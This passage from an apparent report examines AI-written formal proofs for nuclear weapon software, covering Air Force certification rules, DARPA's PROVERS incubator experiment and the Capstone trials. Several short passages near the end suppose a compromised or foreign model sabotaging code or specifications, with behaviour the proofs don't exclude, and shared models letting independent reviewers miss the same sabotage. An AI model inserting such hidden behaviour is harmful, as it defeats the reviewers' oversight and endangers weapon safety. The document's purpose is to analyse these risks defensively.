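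At the end, the reviewers should compile the source themselves and compare the result bit for bit with the program the developers delivered. This would expose tampering on the developers' build machine, but not a backdoor like the one in liblzma if both groups built from the same compromised release package.

Most requirements in the manual include a sentence about what "verification activities should prove". Here, "prove" means to show by test, demonstration, inspection or analysis. The manual doesn't mention mathematical proof of programs or AI. A machine-checked proof would presumably count as analysis, but nothing in the manual guarantees credit for it. The proof couldn't replace the final tests, which must run the production software on production-equivalent hardware or a demonstrably equivalent simulation.

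Several of the Air Force's rules would shape a project with AI-written proofs:

| Rule in the manual | Consequence for the project |
|---|---|
| New application software uses Ada, C or C++ | SPARK, Frama-C and the Verified Software Toolchain fit, but the Rust tools don't |
| Source code, including generated code, should be easy to audit | The model can't choose an obscure program because it is easy to prove |
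| Models and documents can't be the sole basis of evaluation | A proof about a Lean model isn't enough |
| A changed tool chain calls for a new review | Moving an existing program to CompCert has a price |
| Certification covers a complete release | Proving one component doesn't get it certified separately |
| Stored states must remain distinguishable after two bits flip | The proof has to connect bit patterns with the model's true and false |

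The rule about flipped bits shows how a simple proof can leave out what a safety engineer cares about. The interlock's Lean model stores the fault record as true or false. If the C program stored it as 1 or 0, one flipped bit would erase a fault. The rule calls for patterns that lie far apart:

```c
#define FAULT_CLEAR    0x35   /* 00110101 */
#define FAULT_LATCHED  0xCB   /* 11001011 */
```

These differ in seven of their eight bits, so two flipped bits can't turn one into the other. The program can treat any byte except `0x35` as a fault. The compiler may undo this protection by storing a single bit instead if it detects that the program only stores two values in that byte. The outputs are the same as long as the memory works, so a theorem like CompCert's would still hold after the change. The developers would have to inspect the object code, or prove something about it, to know that the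 patterns are still there.

The manual doesn't require certification of compilers or test software, though it recommends mature tools from reputable suppliers. A proof checker would probably fall into the same class. Developers must, however, obtain compilers without the vendor learning that they are for a nuclear weapon system, for example by buying them anonymously. This is meant to stop a vendor from planting malicious code for one customer.

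The manual also forbids continuous delivery, the frequent automated release of updates, for nuclear critical software. The independent reviewers must examine a changed release before anyone fields it. AI may repair the proofs overnight, but the release must still wait for that review.

These rules are changing. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 experts from government and industry met for three days to rewrite the manual. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the meeting to June 2025 and says publication was expected later that year, but no newer edition appears to be public. The Pentagon has also revised the four nuclear surety standards behind the manual, which require positive measures against accidental detonation, unauthorized use, inadvertent use,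 and theft or loss of control. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and the revision adds cybersecurity. The manual still quotes the older wording.

### An incubator as a test case

DARPA is funding tools that would let ordinary engineers produce this kind of evidence. Its PROVERS programme (Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) aims to fit formal methods into normal product development. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, leads INSPECTA, one of the programme's teams.

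Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, describe their experiments with coding agents. They start from objections a certifier might raise. Code from a language model has no recorded rationale and no link to the requirements, and the same requirements may produce different code on the next run. They call it folly to generate a "pile of code" the developers don't understand. In their approach, the agent also writes a model of the system with contracts that people can inspect, and a verifier checks the code against the contracts.

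The example is the Isolette, an infant incubator from a 2009 US Federal Aviation Administration handbook on requirements. A thermostat keeps the air within a range, and an alarm sounds if it fails. The requirements take up 37 pages of a 147-page document and combine English text, tables and figures.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, first received the requirement files with plain prompts and had to write contracts in GUMBO, a specialized language with few public examples for a model to learn from. It kept falling back on an older modelling language and did not finish a single block of contracts.

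The researchers then took examples that had worked and extracted reusable rules from them. Each rule matches a pattern of English to a pattern of contract. One of them looks roughly like this:

```
"If <guard>, then <out> shall be <value>"
  →  case <ID> "<page of the requirements document>":
       assume <guard>;
       guarantee <out> == <value>;
```

The contract includes the requirement's identifier and a page reference, so an auditor can trace the requirement to the contract. Another rule requires the agent to store the last command when a requirement implies memory. For example, the incubator's heater turns on below the desired range and off above it, but inside the range its setting "shall not be changed". The contract can't express "unchanged" without the stored command.

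With these rules, the agent wrote contracts, ran the verifier, and used its error messages to repair them. The published figures for the two runs are:

| | Plain prompts | Rules and verifier feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 or 5.1 Max | GPT-5.2 Max |
| Time | 33 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Input tokens | about 19 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | 85,000 | 51,800 |
| Reasoning tokens | 54,000 | 36,000 |
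| Result | No finished block of contracts | More than 40 contracts, and code that passed verification |

In a related experiment, the agent adapted application code in Slang, a subset of Scala. It fixed about 17 type errors and got the program to pass every check in under 20 minutes, with people giving only high-level approval.

This is one small case, reported by the people who built the system. The model changed between the two runs, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rules. The researchers also developed and tested their method on the same example, the incubator. In *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues note that experts curated the rules. They also describe the application logic as "predefined", so the agent did not invent the whole program.

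In the same abstract, the team claims a 58-fold increase in task throughput, but its slides give 0.06 and 1.67 for the two runs, a factor of about 28. Neither ratio means much because the first run finished almost nothing.

The verifier shows that the code meets the contracts and that the components' assumptions about each other are consistent. People still have to compare the contracts with the English requirements, and the page references make this quicker. The team planned to work next on Rust code verified with Verus on seL4, and on a second example from another company.

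### The Capstone projects

DARPA is separately paying for trials of formal methods on equipment the armed forces already use. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months each that measure the security gained and the cost, time and expertise the methods require. DARPA also hopes that proofs will speed up the granting of authority to operate, the approval a US military system needs before it can run on a network. A shared best-practices guide would then help other programmes adopt the tools.

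DARPA announced in June 2025 that the first project concerns the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone (*Accelerating cyber resilience*, 2025). MeriTalk reports that DARPA is offering to fund "red teams", groups of friendly attackers, to test systems before and after the change. This is sensible because it measures what an attacker can do, not just how much code has a proof. A smaller scheme, the Accelerator, uses the same before-and-after tests in 18-month projects that pair toolmakers with defence contractors. DARPA has Capstone pilots with each of the military services and with NASA.

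No results from the MQ-9 project appear to be public. The 24-month project began in June 2025, so it should end in mid-2027. In May 2026, Shull, speaking for the Pentagon's research office, said the Capstones would collect data from 2025 to 2028. The results will bear only indirectly on AI-written proofs. They could show whether proofs in general make a weapon system harder to attack and whether the authorities accept them as evidence.

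The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes an earlier test in which a red team hacked the system on an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, but could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. This is the Army's own summary, and outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was without details of the attack.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has told the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into production. Shull's draft has five levels of assurance:

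1. an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture
2. a description of every valid input at every interface
3. a certificate of memory safety
4. models and proofs of stated properties
5. specifications of full functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats

A contract could then name a level, and the government would know what to expect for its money. The plan was still "pre-decisional" in May 2026, and Shull was asking his audience what evidence the government should require and which existing policies stood in the way. An AI-written proof would belong at the fourth or fifth level, where the expertise of the government's reviewers matters most.

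### What the nuclear weapon laboratories have disclosed

Sandia uses formal methods on its own controllers, and Daigle (2025), in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, lists it with Amazon and the Air Force among the organizations that use them today. There is much less public evidence about its use of AI. Armstrong listed machine learning among Sandia's research interests and wanted to apply it to finding and repairing proofs, to verified compilers, and to generating formal models of high-consequence systems. Generating models would give AI the largest role, because a model generated from a description of a system helps determine what the proofs are about.

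The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) compared how well 12 language models prepare code for formal verification. The main difficulty was floating-point arithmetic. PNNL belongs to the Department of Energy but doesn't design nuclear weapons. In its public summary, PNNL claims progress towards wider adoption but doesn't name the models or say how any of them performed.

None of these public accounts describes an AI-written proof for software in a fielded nuclear weapon system. This is only weak evidence that no such proof exists, since a laboratory might well keep the work classified. But outsiders have no precedent to cite, and a certifier who receives the first such proof may have no accepted procedure for judging it.

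### Specifications that can't leave the building

Most of the strong results described earlier came from commercial models that run on the provider's computers. A developer who uses one sends the provider the specification, the code and the proof assistant's errors. For a nuclear weapon, much of that is classified, so the developer cannot use an ordinary commercial account. The Air Force's rule about anonymous purchases points to a related problem, although it covers compilers and similar tools rather than models that write source code. A provider that reads the requirements knows what its customer is building, and anyone who had compromised the provider would know which answers to corrupt.

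A provider can install its model on a classified network. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. This keeps classified information on the network, but the laboratory depends on the provider for new versions.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can run on a machine with no outside connection, and its users don't have to tell the developer what they are using it for. Such models are useful but not the best at long proofs, as Kimi K2.6's results on Iris showed. They may be good enough for a controller as small as Sandia's, especially if engineers split the proof into short lemmas.

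A laboratory could also train a small model on its own proofs, as He and colleagues did with seL4. But an organization that has verified only a few small controllers would have far less human-written proof to train on than seL4 provided.

Kimi and the DeepSeek models in these studies come from Chinese companies, which would be a concern for a US weapon programme. The kernel would reject an invalid proof from either one, so using them only for proofs carries little risk if the checking is strict. The risk is much greater if the same model also writes the program or the specification, because it could then add behaviour that the theorems don't exclude. The Air Force can bar particular tools or vendors from work on nuclear critical software, based on intelligence that the developers may never see.

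Developers could instead send only fragments to a commercial model, with the names replaced. The lemma about the interlock's timer would then be a statement about a list and a counter that reveals nothing about a press. This works for isolated lemmas, but hundreds of them together could reveal the controller's structure. Someone with a clearance would also have to review each fragment before it was sent. The final proof, with its real names, would stay on the developers' own network.

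Tahat and colleagues propose a shared research enclave where DARPA's contractors could train and compare models under common rules. It would keep proprietary data out by default and preserve approved copies of the models so others could reproduce the results. This would help with research on unclassified examples, but classified specifications would need a separate system.

### Reviewers and decades of service

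A person who reviews a specification for a weapon needs a security clearance, an understanding of the weapon and the ability to read Lean, Rocq or a contract language. The Air Force's independence rule worsens the shortage of experts that Shull describes, because a project needs two groups of experts and can't move people freely between them. AI reduces the work of writing proofs, but it also makes it practical to prove more software, and people must review each additional specification.

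Models could help the second group, but the manual doesn't address the risks of both organizations using the same model. If both use it to decide what could go wrong, they would be likely to overlook the same sabotage, even if they are independent on paper. If the reviewers fine-tuned a model on their secret procedures and the developers later used it, the reviewers' methods could leak even though nobody had changed jobs. The reviewers could reduce both risks by using a model from a different company on separate machines.

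Nuclear weapon software also stays in use for a long time. The Air Force manual allows developers to maintain old certified software under the standard that applied when they wrote it, and one of its examples dates from 1988. Developers generally have to keep the original programming language too. A proof may therefore need repair long after the commercial model that wrote it is no longer available.

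Open-weight models have an advantage for defence and nuclear systems because developers can store the model's files under configuration control with the compiler, the kernel and the proof. They can then run the model again whenever the program changes, provided they keep hardware that can run it. No company could withdraw the stored model, and it could still do routine proof repairs, though developers would have no reason to prefer it if better models were available to them.
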